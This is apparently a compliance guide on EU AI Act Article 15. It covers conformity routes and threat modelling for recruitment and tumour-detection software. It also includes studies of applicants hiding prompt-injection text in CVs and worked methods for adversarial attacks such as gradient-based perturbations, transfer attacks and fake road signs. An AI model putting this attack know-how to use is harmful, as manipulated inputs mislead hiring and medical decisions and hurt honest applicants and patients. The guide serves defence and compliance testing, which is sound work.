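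That conclusion would be risky because a recital cannot override an article. A safer declaration identifies the Article 15 requirements and cites the test reports that support each claim. When the Commission proposed the amendment in November 2025, it promised guidelines on how the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act fit together. Those guidelines could clarify what a declaration must contain.

This route therefore saves a provider some duplicate paperwork but little of the technical work. It also starts nine days late for Annex III systems, because Article 15 applies to them from 2 December 2027 and the main requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act apply from 11 December. Providers that want to use the route should have their declaration ready by 2 December.

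#### Accuracy and robustness still apply

Article 42(3) covers only cybersecurity, and Article 12(1) expressly leaves the accuracy and robustness requirements in place. A recruitment company with complete documentation under the Cyber Resilience Act still has to declare how accurately its software ranks applicants and show that the software can handle damaged files.

### Route 3: a cybersecurity certificate

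Under Article 42(2), a system with a certificate from a European scheme under the Cybersecurity Act of 2019 is presumed to comply with the parts of Article 15 that the certificate covers, provided that the Official Journal contains a reference to the scheme. A statement of conformity, which a manufacturer issues after assessing its own product, has the same effect if the scheme allows one.

This limit matters because general security certificates may not cover attacks on AI models. The first European scheme, the EUCC, uses the Common Criteria, an international method for evaluating products such as chips and smart cards. An evaluator tests the product against a "security target", a document that lists the threats and the protections claimed. If the target lists only break-ins and data theft, the certificate is no evidence that a model resists altered scans or hidden instructions. Anyone relying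 on a certificate should therefore also read its security target.

A certificate also applies to the version the evaluator tested, which suits a chip better than a model that its provider retrains every few months. Until a scheme covers attacks on AI, certificates will probably be most useful for the components around a model, such as the hardware that stores encryption keys.

### Who checks the evidence

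A route determines which evidence a provider can rely on. Article 43 determines who checks the evidence before the system goes on sale.

For most Annex III systems, including recruitment software, the provider assesses compliance itself. Under this procedure, called internal control, the provider checks its quality management system and technical documentation against the AI Act, signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE marking. No outsider has to see the evidence first, although the authorities can ask for it later.

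Providers of biometric systems, such as facial recognition, can choose internal control only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Otherwise they need a notified body. If a standard is missing, these providers can therefore lose their choice of procedure, whereas a recruitment company loses only the presumption of conformity.

Products under Section A of Annex I follow the procedure in their own sector's law, and the assessment includes Article 15. If a system falls under both Section A and Annex III, the sector's procedure applies. The new Article 43(3) clarifies that adding AI to a product does not in itself oblige the manufacturer to use a notified body.

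In some sectors, manufacturers can assess their own products if they apply harmonised standards. For products with high-risk AI, they can do this only if they have also applied standards or common specifications for all of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. As long as robustness has neither, they cannot assess these products themselves, however strong their evidence on the other requirements.

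Notified bodies already approved under a sector's law may assess high-risk AI if their approval included checks on certain AI Act criteria. They must apply for designation under the AI Act within 18 months of the amendment's entry into force, by late January 2028.

Relying on the Cyber Resilience Act to show compliance does not usually change who checks the system. Under Article 12(2) of that act, the AI Act's procedure covers the cybersecurity requirements of both acts. Article 12(3) makes an exception for some products that the Cyber Resilience Act treats as "important" or "critical". If such a product would otherwise undergo only internal control, the Cyber Resilience Act's stricter procedure applies to its cybersecurity.

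### The choice for three providers

#### Installed recruitment software

The first company sells a program that employers install on their own computers to rank CVs. The program can connect to a network, so the company has to comply with the Cyber Resilience Act. The second route is the natural choice because it uses work that the company already has to do.

The company should add hidden instructions and poisoned training data to its risk assessment, test its defences against them and refer to the results in its declaration. It can use the draft standard prEN 18282 to plan this work, and rely on the final standard once the Commission has cited it. It needs separate evidence of accuracy and robustness. Under internal control, the company checks everything itself.

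If the program sends CVs to the company's servers for ranking, those servers probably belong in the assessment as well. The Cyber Resilience Act covers remote processing designed by the manufacturer, or under its responsibility, if the product could not perform one of its functions without it.

#### A purely hosted service

The second company offers the same ranking through a website, so employers install nothing. The Cyber Resilience Act regulates products and generally does not cover a purely hosted service, in which case the company cannot use Article 42(3). The company may have duties under NIS2, the EU's directive on the security of important services and infrastructure, but meeting them does not create a presumption of conformity under the AI Act.

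The remaining options are harmonised standards and certificates, and neither is much help yet. For now the company should prepare to demonstrate compliance directly, using prEN 18282 as its plan and its own test results as evidence. It can switch to the standard later without starting again. Like the first company, it uses internal control and has to be ready by 2 December 2027.

The two companies may run the same model and face the same dishonest applicants. They show compliance in different ways because one sells a product and the other a service, so the service company should not take its exclusion from the Cyber Resilience Act as a sign of lower risk. It could release an installed app that depends on its servers, which would probably bring both the app and those server functions under the act. But it would then have to meet all of the act's other duties too, which is a lot of extra work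 for a simpler way to show compliance.

#### A medical device

The third company makes the software that looks for tumours in scans. It cannot use the second route because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes products under the EU's Medical Devices Regulation. A notified body already has to assess the software because it is in Class IIa or above, and from 2 August 2028 that assessment will cover the requirements of Article 15. Harmonised standards would make the assessment easier, but the company would still need a notified body.

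Medical device law already requires IT security, so the company can build on its existing documentation. It should add tests with altered scans and document where its training data and ready-made components came from. It should also ask soon whether its notified body intends to apply for designation under the AI Act, because changing assessors shortly before the deadline could delay sales.

The rules for this company may still change. New Article 2(13) requires the Commission to specify by 2 August 2027 where a sector's law already gives equivalent protection, so that the AI Act's duties can be limited there. The pending proposal to move medical devices to Section B would go further. The company would still be unwise to postpone its security tests, because Article 2(13) allows duties to be limited only where the sector's law gives equivalent protection, and under the Section B proposal, medical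 device law would have to incorporate requirements that correspond to Article 15.

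## Working out which attacks matter and what they cost in accuracy

Whichever route a provider chooses, it has to know which attacks its system faces and how much harm each could do. The maker of the tumour software cannot guard against every attack equally, and its notified body may ask why it put more effort into protecting against altered scans than against stolen training data.

The draft standard prEN 18282, which iTeh lists for publication on 12 January 2027, gives an order for this work. CEN-CENELEC arrange the steps as follows:

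1. Determine the circumstances in which the system operates and the assets that need protection.
2. Identify vulnerabilities specific to AI.
3. Identify the threats.
4. Determine which risks are relevant and which are acceptable.
5. Select and implement measures.

Testing and documentation come afterwards. The free sample of the draft includes this order and the main definitions but not the detailed requirements, so a provider that wants to claim it followed the draft needs the full text. The results feed into the risk management that Article 9 of the Act already requires, because CEN-CENELEC do not create a separate system for cybersecurity risks.

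The idea of starting from a risk assessment is older than the draft. The European Commission's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act* (2023), a report by its Joint Research Centre on what was then a proposal, offered four guiding principles:

- The requirement concerns the whole AI system, and its individual parts only indirectly.
- Compliance requires a security risk assessment that takes the system's design into account.
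- Security needs an integrated and continuous approach that combines proven cybersecurity practice with controls specific to AI.
- The state of the art for securing AI models has limits.

A system with a vulnerable model can still comply if other parts of the system reduce the risk enough. The Joint Research Centre warned that this may not always be possible, and that some high-risk systems using emerging AI technologies may be unable to comply. A provider can therefore conclude from a risk assessment that it should narrow the system's intended purpose or not sell it.

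CEN-CENELEC are more flexible. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, they let the provider use alternative measures and justify them in the technical documentation.

### Circumstances, assets and vulnerabilities

CEN-CENELEC distinguishes a system's environment, the long-term factors around it, from its circumstances, the short-term conditions that enable or shape a risk. For example, the layout of a hospital's network is part of the environment, while a contractor's temporary access to that network is a circumstance. A provider that describes only the normal set-up will miss the times when an attack is easiest.

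The draft has a binding annex on AI-specific assets. For the tumour software, an inventory would include the training scans and their labels, the ready-made image model, the finished model's parameters and the live scans. It should also include the configuration, which CEN-CENELEC define to cover system prompts (standing instructions to a language model) and settings that influence the model's behaviour. One such setting is the score above which the software marks a scan as suspicious. Anyone who can raise that score can make the software miss tumours without changing the model or the scans.

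Vulnerabilities are harder to list than assets. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023) summarises a 2022 workshop of security specialists, researchers and lawyers on how weaknesses in AI differ from ordinary software bugs. AI weaknesses generally arise from the interaction between the training data and the training method, so developers often cannot predict them before training the model. Fixing them may mean retraining, which can be expensive and can make the model worse on normal inputs.

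Weaknesses can also appear or disappear when the provider updates a model, and versions adapted for different hospitals may have different weaknesses. A list of vulnerabilities is therefore reliable only for the version the provider examined.

The workshop also found it hard to say what counts as an attack. A person may wear sunglasses to confuse a face recognition system, or because it is sunny. Recruitment has the same problem, since every CV is an attempt to influence the reader. A provider can reduce the uncertainty by writing down in advance what applicants may do, such as praising themselves in visible text, and what they may not do, such as hiding text from the human reader.

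Providers should establish early whether the system keeps learning after release. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) describes real poisoning of Microsoft's chatbot Tay, attempts on Gmail's spam filter and an incident at the malware-checking service VirusTotal. In all three cases, the attackers acted after release and relied on the system learning from new data. Attackers cannot do this to a model with fixed parameters, although its provider can still introduce poisoned data when retraining it.

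### What the attacker wants

*Adversarial Machine Learning* is the current edition of NIST AI 100-2, the US standards institute's taxonomy of attacks. It has one part for predictive AI, such as the tumour software, and another for generative AI, such as chatbots. Recruitment software may use a generative model to make a prediction about an applicant, so its provider should check both parts.

The taxonomy groups attacks by the attacker's goal. The table applies the four goals to the two example systems.

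| Goal | Example | Where the damage shows |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity violation: get outputs that suit the attacker | An altered scan gets the result "clear" | Error rates on manipulated cases |
| Availability breakdown: deny others timely and reliable service | Poisoned training data makes the software unreliable on every scan, or special inputs slow it down | Overall accuracy, response times |
| Privacy compromise: obtain restricted information | A rival copies the model by collecting its answers | Rarely in any accuracy figure |
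| Misuse enablement (generative AI): get around limits on what the system may produce | A user makes a recruitment chatbot write harmful text | Not in the accuracy of the rankings |

Integrity attacks can be untargeted, where any wrong output will do, or targeted, where the attacker wants one particular output.

Causing any error is the same as causing a particular error when software can answer only "suspicious" or "clear", because each scan has only one possible wrong answer. The two goals differ in a system that sorts emergency patients into five levels of urgency, where a vandal is satisfied with any wrong level while a patient who wants to be seen first needs the top one. A test that counts only errors that produce the top level will show fewer successful attacks than a test that counts every error, so the provider has to say which count it used.

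Vassilev and colleagues use the word "targeted" differently for poisoning, to mean that the attack changes the model's answers on a few chosen cases. Availability poisoning makes the model worse on everything, and it usually shows up in the standard metrics because performance falls so far. Poisoning aimed at a few patients, like a backdoor, may leave those metrics almost unchanged, so the provider may not notice it.

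The taxonomy gives each attack a code, which is convenient for a risk register. In June 2025, Vassilev and colleagues reported an error on one page of the code index, so a provider should check NIST's corrections before copying the codes.

### Describing the attacker

A threat such as "adversarial examples" is too general to test, so the provider also has to describe the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and budget.

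A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, while a black-box attacker knows little or nothing about how it works inside. Grey-box attackers are in between and may know the type of model but not its parameters. NIST's definition of white-box attacks includes adaptive attacks, which take account of the defences in place.

Access means what the attacker can use or change: the training data, the model, its source code or the live inputs. For generative AI, NIST adds the documents and web pages the system reads while in use. Many attackers can only submit inputs and see the outputs.

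The taxonomy has no separate heading for the attacker's budget, but it often determines whether an attack succeeds. The budget includes money, time, the number of attempts, the share of the training data the attacker can change and how far an input may differ from the original. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to find an input that fools a classifier. A limit of 1,000 queries a day would therefore do little to stop a patient attacker.

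Here are three descriptions for the example systems.

| | Job applicant | Intruder in the hospital's network | Contributor to a public image collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | A high rank for one CV | "Clear" for chosen patients | A backdoor in models trained on the collection |
| Knowledge | That the employer probably uses automated screening | Possibly everything, with a stolen copy of the model | The public images and common training methods |
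| Access | The applicant's own CV | Scans on their way to the software | Some training images, and later a scan with the trigger |
| Budget | One CV per vacancy and free software | Changes a radiologist would not notice | As many images as the collection accepts |

The applicant's column follows Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), who assume in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* that applicants fully control their own PDF but cannot see or query the employer's system.

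A description like this can also show where to stop an attack. The contributor has to act twice, first on the training data and then on a live scan, so the provider and the hospital each have a chance to block the backdoor.

Real attackers often use simple methods. Researchers have studied at length how text can be computed to steer a particular model, but Zhang and colleagues found no CVs that contained such text. Vassilev and colleagues describe a similar finding for a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 pages that the detector could not classify confidently, and the attackers had only cropped, masked or blurred images.

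Testing only for easy attacks would be a mistake, because a provider that blocks them gives attackers more reason to try harder ones. A sensible test plan covers at least two attackers, the one the provider expects and one who knows the system thoroughly.

### How often does this happen?

CEN-CENELEC define a cybersecurity risk as a combination of the size of a loss or disruption and its probability. The public record from 2025 and 2026 contains little evidence about probability. It documents many attempts to manipulate recruitment software, but does not appear to contain a confirmed case in which manipulation changed the output of a high-risk system in real use.

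#### Hidden text in CVs

In the largest field study, Zhang and colleagues searched 196,682 anonymised CVs from hireEZ, a recruitment software company, for text that a computer can extract but a person cannot see, such as white letters on a white page. They used a program to pick out text that was tiny or blended into its background, then a language model to assess whether someone had hidden it to manipulate the screening. They flagged 2,030 CVs, or about 1%.

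The researchers are too confident in calling that figure a conservative lower bound. Their manual checks suggest that about 14% of the flags were false alarms, such as decorative text and template leftovers. Without those, the rate would be about 0.9%.

On the other hand, the program may have missed some cases. The researchers read 100 CVs that both of their detection methods had passed and found no hidden text. But a sample of 100 cannot rule out hidden text in up to about 3% of the CVs that passed, which would be more CVs than were flagged in total. The true rate is probably near 1% but could be higher.

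More than 90% of the flagged CVs contained no instructions. Most of these applicants hid lists of skills, and others hid invented experience or requirements copied from the job advertisement. The study's percentages imply that only about 140 CVs, or one in 1,400, contained an explicit instruction to the software. Duke University's article about the study, *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, is therefore misleading when it reports hidden instructions in at least 1% of CVs.

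The distinction between hidden keywords and hidden instructions matters for the duties in Article 15 because only hidden instructions exploit a weakness specific to AI. The study found hidden keywords even in CVs from 2019, before screening with language models was common. A provider still has to deal with hidden keywords, but their frequency is weak evidence of how often applicants attack the language model itself.

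The trend is also less clear than the headlines suggest. In the dataset that goes back furthest, the share of manipulated CVs was between 0.6% and 0.8% from 2019 to 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. In the other dataset, the estimated number of manipulated CVs kept growing even as their share fell, because more people were applying.

Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the hidden text helped anyone. Their data contained no hiring decisions, and they chose not to experiment on live systems because that could have harmed applicants.

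#### Anecdotes and experiments

Individual reports do not fill this gap. Ohio Employer Law Blog's *If you don't know about prompt injection yet, you need to* (2026) describes an applicant who hid an instruction in a CV and reported getting an interview within 24 hours and two more that week. The author comments that nobody knows whether the instruction was the reason. The applicant may simply have been well qualified.

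Srivastava (2026), in *Job seekers are hiding AI prompts in resumes to influence hiring decisions*, reports that the head of the captioning company InnoCaption found a hidden prompt in an application for a legal and compliance job. This is good evidence that applicants try the method, but not that it works.

Researchers can test the effect by giving a model the same document with and without the added text. Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, ran controlled experiments with self-promotional text that adds no qualifications but aims to influence the model's evaluation. Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Science Report 5*, studied how hidden instructions affect AI grading, which matters because the Act also treats the assessment of students as high-risk. Such experiments can show that a model is vulnerable,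 but not how often people exploit the weakness or whether an employer's other checks would catch an attack.

These studies also use different definitions. Zhang and colleagues count hidden keywords as prompt injection, and Baxi and colleagues count self-promotion without new qualifications. A provider should not combine a rate from one study with a success rate from another unless both describe the same behaviour.

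#### Older cases and missing evidence

Confirmed changes in output come from older cases. Vassilev and colleagues cite US prosecutors' account of a New Jersey man who used wigs to get fake driving licences past the face recognition service ID.me, as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud. The service also recorded more than 80,000 attempts to fool its identity checks in the second half of 2020. The case shows that money attracts attackers, as the workshop participants in Musser and colleagues' report expected. But it is an imperfect precedent for high-risk AI, because the AI Act's high-risk category for biometrics excludes checks that only confirm a person's claimed identity.

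The shortage of confirmed cases is weak evidence of safety. A successful attack on the tumour software would look like an ordinary missed tumour, and an employer who interviews an applicant with a manipulated CV has no reason to investigate. Employers who keep the original files could produce better evidence by removing the hidden text from a suspicious CV, ranking it again with the same version of the software and checking whether its position changes.

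### Measuring the loss

The other half of a risk is the size of the damage. Two figures describe how well a system withstands manipulation:

Accuracy under attack = correct outputs when a stated attacker may manipulate inputs ÷ all cases tested

Attack success rate = attempts in which the attacker gets the output they wanted ÷ all attempts

Neither figure can be interpreted unless the provider states what the attacker may change. If the attacker cannot change a scan at all, accuracy under attack equals clean accuracy, and the software looks perfectly secure. If the attacker may replace a patient's scan with one from a healthy person, the attack nearly always succeeds, because the tumour is no longer in the image for any model to detect. A provider could report almost any figure it liked by choosing limits between these extremes.

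An attack's success rate also depends on the number of attempts. If an attack works 5% of the time and each attempt is independent, an attacker with 20 attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Reported success rates of 5% and 64% can therefore describe the same software, tested with one attempt and with 20.

### An example with 10,000 scans

Suppose the tumour software examines 10,000 scans, of which 1,000 show a tumour. It finds 90% of the tumours (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 95% of the healthy scans (its specificity). It finds 900 tumours and clears 8,550 of the 9,000 healthy scans, so 9,450 of its 10,000 answers are correct and its clean accuracy is 94.5%.

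An attacker now manipulates 200 of the scans with tumours. The software would have found 180 of those tumours, and the attack makes it miss 80% of them, or 144. It misses the other 20 with or without the attack.

| | Without the attack | With the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Tumours found | 900 | 756 |
| Tumours missed | 100 | 244 |
| Healthy scans cleared | 8,550 | 8,550 |
| False alarms | 450 | 450 |
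| Accuracy | 94.5% | 93.06% |
| Specificity | 95% | 95% |
| Sensitivity, all tumours | 90% | 75.6% |
| Sensitivity, the 200 manipulated scans | 90% | 18% |

The number of missed tumours more than doubles, and the software finds only 36 of the 200 tumours in the scans the attacker altered. But accuracy falls by less than one and a half percentage points, which a hospital might attribute to a slightly harder group of patients.

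#### Why accuracy hides the attack

The arithmetic works for any numbers. Let *p* be the share of cases that are positive, *s* the sensitivity without an attack, *m* the share of positive cases the attacker manipulates and *a* the share of the otherwise correct answers on those cases that the attack flips. Then:

Fall in accuracy = *p* × *s* × *m* × *a* = 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.0144

Sensitivity under attack = *s* × (1 − *m* × *a*) = 0.9 × (1 − 0.16) = 0.756

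Unlike sensitivity under attack, the fall in accuracy depends on *p*. If only 1% of the scans showed a tumour, the same attack would lower accuracy by 0.144 percentage points, but sensitivity would still fall to 75.6%. Accuracy is therefore least informative when the condition is rare, as it often is in screening.

The provider can measure *a* in a test, because it depends mainly on the software and on what the attacker knows and can change. The provider can only guess *m*, because it depends on how many scans the attacker can reach and the provider doesn't run the hospital's network. If the attacker reached every scan with a tumour, overall sensitivity would fall to 18% and accuracy to 87.3%. Software that marked every scan as clear would be more accurate, at 90%.

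#### Three success rates for one attack

The success rate also depends on how success is defined. The attack changed 144 of the 180 answers that would have been correct (80%), or 144 of the answers for all 200 manipulated scans (72%). The attacker wanted "clear" for all 200 patients and got it for 164 (82%), including the 20 whose tumours the software would have missed anyway.

Under the definition above, the attack success rate is 82%. The 80% figure is more useful for judging the effect of the attack, because it leaves out mistakes the software would have made without it. A provider can report either figure as long as it states the numerator and denominator.

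#### Which figures to watch

The provider of the tumour software should track sensitivity on manipulated scans, because it shows the danger to a patient whose scan has been altered and does not require guessing how many scans the attacker can reach. Overall sensitivity under attack is also useful if the provider states the assumed share of manipulated scans. The provider should also track specificity, because another attacker might try to overwhelm the radiologists with false alarms.

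In recruitment, the attacker usually wants the opposite error, a positive result the applicant does not deserve. Suppose 500 people apply for 20 interviews, and hidden instructions in CVs get three unsuitable applicants onto the shortlist in place of three suitable ones. Six of the 500 decisions are now wrong, so accuracy falls by only 1.2 percentage points, but 15% of the interviews go to the wrong people. The provider should therefore measure how often manipulated CVs from unsuitable applicants reach the shortlist, and how many suitable applicants they push out.

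Ordinary monitoring is a poor substitute for these tests, because the hospital does not know which scans someone has altered. It might notice that the share of scans marked suspicious has fallen from 13.5% to 12.1%, but a change in the mix of patients could also cause that drop. To measure sensitivity on altered scans, the provider has to take scans with known diagnoses and alter them itself, based on a written description of the attacker.

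### Ranking the risks and choosing measures

The provider can now rank risks by severity and probability, and it should count harm to the people affected as well as to organisations. A note in the draft standard links cybersecurity risk to harm to an organisation, but the same draft also contains the AI Act's definition of risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity and is not limited to organisations. Missing 144 more tumours may expose a hospital to legal claims and damage its reputation, but it may also lead to late treatment or death for patients.

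For the recruitment software, hidden text in CVs belongs near the top of the list. Applicants can add it easily. If its applicants resemble those in the hireEZ data, a service that handles 100,000 CVs a year could expect about 1,000 with hidden text and about 70 with explicit instructions. Each case usually affects only one vacancy, but it harms honest applicants who will never find out.

Altered scans have to be judged differently because recent records don't provide a rate from which to estimate their probability. An intruder would need both access to the network and a way to fool the model, but the possible harm is so serious that the provider should not treat missing data as a probability of zero. It can assess how hard the attack would be and who would gain from it, and test what happens if the intruder succeeds. The probability of poisoned training data may be just as hard to estimate,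 but one successful attack could affect every hospital that uses the software.

The provider has to decide whether it can accept the risks that remain after this comparison. A useful record of that decision includes the attacker, the evidence for the estimate, the person who accepted the risk and any change that would require the provider to reconsider, such as a new version of the model or a published attack on a similar one.

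CEN-CENELEC group the measures against the attacks listed in Article 15(5) by purpose: prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control (limiting the consequences over time). The contents list shows no such subdivisions for the clause on generative AI, but a provider of recruitment software can still apply the five headings to instructions hidden in CVs. Under "respond", for example, it would have to decide whether to send a manipulated CV to a human recruiter or back to the applicant, and under "resolve", whether to redo earlier rankings that the same trick may have distorted.

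## Defending a trained model against manipulated inputs

The provider of the tumour software cannot count on the hospital to keep every intruder away from the scans, so it also wants a model that gives the right answer even when a scan has been altered. Defences differ in what they guarantee and in how much they reduce accuracy on unaltered scans. To compare them, it helps to know how an attacker finds an alteration that works.

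### How an attacker finds a harmful change

During training, a program calculates the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answers are. It then calculates the gradient, which shows how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss. An attacker with a copy of the model keeps the parameters fixed and calculates the gradient with respect to the input, which shows how the loss would change if each pixel of the scan became slightly brighter. The attacker then adjusts the pixels to increase the loss.

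Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, do this in a single step, the "fast gradient sign method":

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y))

Here x is the original scan, y its correct label, f the model, L the loss and ∇ₓ L the gradient. The sign function keeps only the direction for each pixel, so every pixel moves up or down by the same small amount, ε. One of the networks tested misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A rule that sends only low-confidence answers to a radiologist would be little help against such an attack.

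The gradient changes as the image changes, so many small steps usually work better than one. After each step of size α, the attacker recalculates the gradient and pulls back any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value:

δₜ = clip(δₜ₋₁ + α × sign(∇ₓ L(f(x + δₜ₋₁), y)), −ε, ε)

Here δ is the total change so far. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, use ten steps of 2/255 during training and limit δ to 8/255, so no pixel in an ordinary image with 256 brightness levels changes by more than eight levels.

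#### An example with four pixels

Suppose a very simple classifier multiplies the brightness of each pixel by a weight, adds the results and marks the scan as suspicious if the total is above zero. The weights are 2, −1, 3 and −2, and the pixels are 0.5, 0.35, 0.3 and 0.6. The score is:

2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.35 + 3 × 0.3 − 2 × 0.6 = 0.35

The attacker wants a lower score. For a linear classifier like this one, the gradient of the score is simply the list of weights, so the attacker darkens the pixels with positive weights and brightens the others. With ε = 0.05, the pixels become 0.45, 0.4, 0.25 and 0.65:

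2 × 0.45 − 1 × 0.4 + 3 × 0.25 − 2 × 0.65 = −0.05

The model now labels the scan "clear". The score fell by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, or 0.05 × 8 = 0.4. Random noise that moved each pixel up or down by 0.05 would flip the answer only once in 16 tries on average, because all four pixels have to move in the direction that lowers the score.

The difference between an attack's effect on the score and that of random noise grows with the size of the image. If an image has 10,000 pixels, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, and ε is 0.01, the attack lowers the score by 1. Random noise with the same ε typically changes it by about 0.01, because most of the small changes cancel out.

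Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like this linear classifier. By the time of *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016), most researchers accepted the explanation. But tests in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) showed that networks are less linear in the direction of an attack than in random directions. The linear classifier is therefore a good guide to how the attack works, but it only partly explains why networks are vulnerable to it.

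### Attacks without a copy of the model

An attacker who sees only the system's outputs can still estimate the gradient. If the four-pixel classifier displays its score, the attacker can brighten the first pixel by 0.01, see the score rise by 0.02 and conclude that the pixel's weight is 2. The attacker can find all four weights with five queries, one for the original scan and one for each pixel. On real images, attackers use fewer queries by changing many pixels at once. *AgroPatch AutoStrike for adversarial patch attacks on plant disease detection models* describes methods that estimate the gradient from outputs and methods that use trial and error.

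The provider can make this harder by displaying only "suspicious" or "clear". The attacker can still look for the point where the label flips, but needs more attempts.

#### Transfer from another model

An attacker who cannot query the system can develop the attack on a similar model. Wang, Yang and colleagues tested this in *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (2025), using seven large ready-made models that turn images of tissue into features for other software to classify. They used one of the models, UNI2-h, and 100,000 images of bowel tissue to compute a single faint noise pattern. Then they added it to new images and measured how well a simple classifier using each model's features could sort them into nine tissue classes.

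With UNI2-h, accuracy fell to 12.27%, close to the 11% expected from guessing among nine equally common classes. The pattern also lowered accuracy on models the researchers had not used to make it, from 97.23% to 25.52% with Virchow2 and from 96.42% to 48.69% with Prov-Gigapath. On a separate collection of tumour images, accuracy fell by about 20%.

The attack did not depend on the final classifier, so a provider that builds on a public model gives attackers much of what they need, even if it keeps its own part secret. But the attacker must be able to add the pattern to the image file, and the pattern causes errors without letting the attacker choose the answer. An intruder who wants the model to output "clear" for a particular patient would need a more precise attack.

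An attacker with full access to a model can succeed with even smaller changes. The review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites results for changes limited to 0.004, or about one brightness level in 255. Accuracy fell to 25.6% on CT scans, 23.9% on mammograms and 6.4% on MRI scans.

#### Stickers and printed signs

Physical attacks change the object in front of the camera instead of the image file. The change has to work at different distances and angles, and the camera may capture the object many times.

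*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested whether stickers could hide stop signs and 25 mph signs from four commercial car models. The stickers had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of sign, attack and car, although some attacks worked every time on certain cars. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the studies that introduced the attacks.

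One likely reason is that many cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed it. A sticker that hides a sign therefore has to work on every scan, while a fake sign has to be detected only once. If the car scans five times and the attack has an independent 50% chance of working each time, the sticker hides the sign in about 3% of drives, while the fake sign is detected in about 97%.

Fake signs seem to be the greater danger. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes tests of signs designed with an image generator. The researchers drove commercial cars past each sign ten times, and the cars displayed the false speed limit or warning in 97% of all runs. They ran the tests on one sunny afternoon, so the rate in rain or at night may differ. The two studies still show why a provider should test the whole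 system, because the same memory that protects a car from stickers makes fake signs more effective.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training, in which the provider attacks its own model and trains it on the altered images, is the most widely studied defence. As a formula:

min_θ E[ max_‖δ‖≤ε L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

The inner maximum is the attacker's search for the most harmful change δ within the limit ε. The outer part is the provider's search for parameters θ that keep the average loss (E) low even after that change.

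Madry and colleagues established this form of the method in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). Every update to the model changes which alterations are worst, so it was not obvious that training on the altered images would solve the combined problem. The paper uses Danskin's theorem to show that the gradient at the worst alteration is a valid direction for training. The theorem assumes a smooth function and a true maximum, but a real attack finds only an approximate maximum.

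Adversarial training therefore offers no guarantee. A provider can show that its model withstood the attacks used to test it, but a better search might find a harmful change within the same limit.

The improvement can still be large. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended models, tests them with AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks. One of its tasks is CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes such as cats and ships. With a limit of 8/255, a model with ordinary training is 94.78% accurate on clean images and 0% accurate under attack. The model from Madry and colleagues' paper scores 87.14% on clean images and 44.04% under attack.

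The computing bill is also large. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, a ten-step attack makes each training step about nine times as expensive.

Adversarial training can also make a model less accurate under ordinary disturbances. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, documents the leaderboard and compares four models on 1,000 photographs with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary model classified 74.4% correctly, while the three adversarially trained models classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. Adversarial training did help on average across many kinds of disturbance. A provider that retrains its model to meet the cybersecurity duty in Article 15(5) should therefore repeat the tests it ran for the robustness duty in Article 15(4).

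### Randomised smoothing

Unlike adversarial training, randomised smoothing can guarantee that a manipulated input won't alter the result, but only when the manipulation is small. The software makes many copies of a scan, adds different random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and returns the most common answer. If a large majority of the noisy copies get the same answer, a small change to the original scan cannot shift enough of them to alter the result.

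The certified radius is the size of the change that the answer is sure to survive. Cohen and colleagues proved the best possible formula for this kind of noise in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019):

R = σ/2 × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

The standard deviation of the noise is σ. The probability that a noisy copy gets the most common answer is p_A, and p_B is the probability of the runner-up. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Since p_B can be at most 1 − p_A, there is a simpler and slightly more cautious version, which *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) also describes:

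R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A)

With noise of 0.5 and a top-class probability of at least 0.9, the radius is at least 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. If the probability were 0.99, it would be 1.16.

The software can only estimate p_A from a sample, so the guarantee holds with high probability. For example, if 930 of 1,000 noisy copies get the same answer, the provider can be 99.9% confident that p_A is at least 0.9. If the copies disagree too much, the software abstains.

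#### What a radius of 0.64 covers

The radius measures the total change to the image, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. A total change of 0.64 spread evenly over all of them is 0.0017 per value, or less than half a brightness level. Changing only two values by half the brightness range each gives a total of 0.71, which is outside the radius. The guarantee in this example covers extremely faint noise across the whole image but doesn't cover even a tiny sticker.

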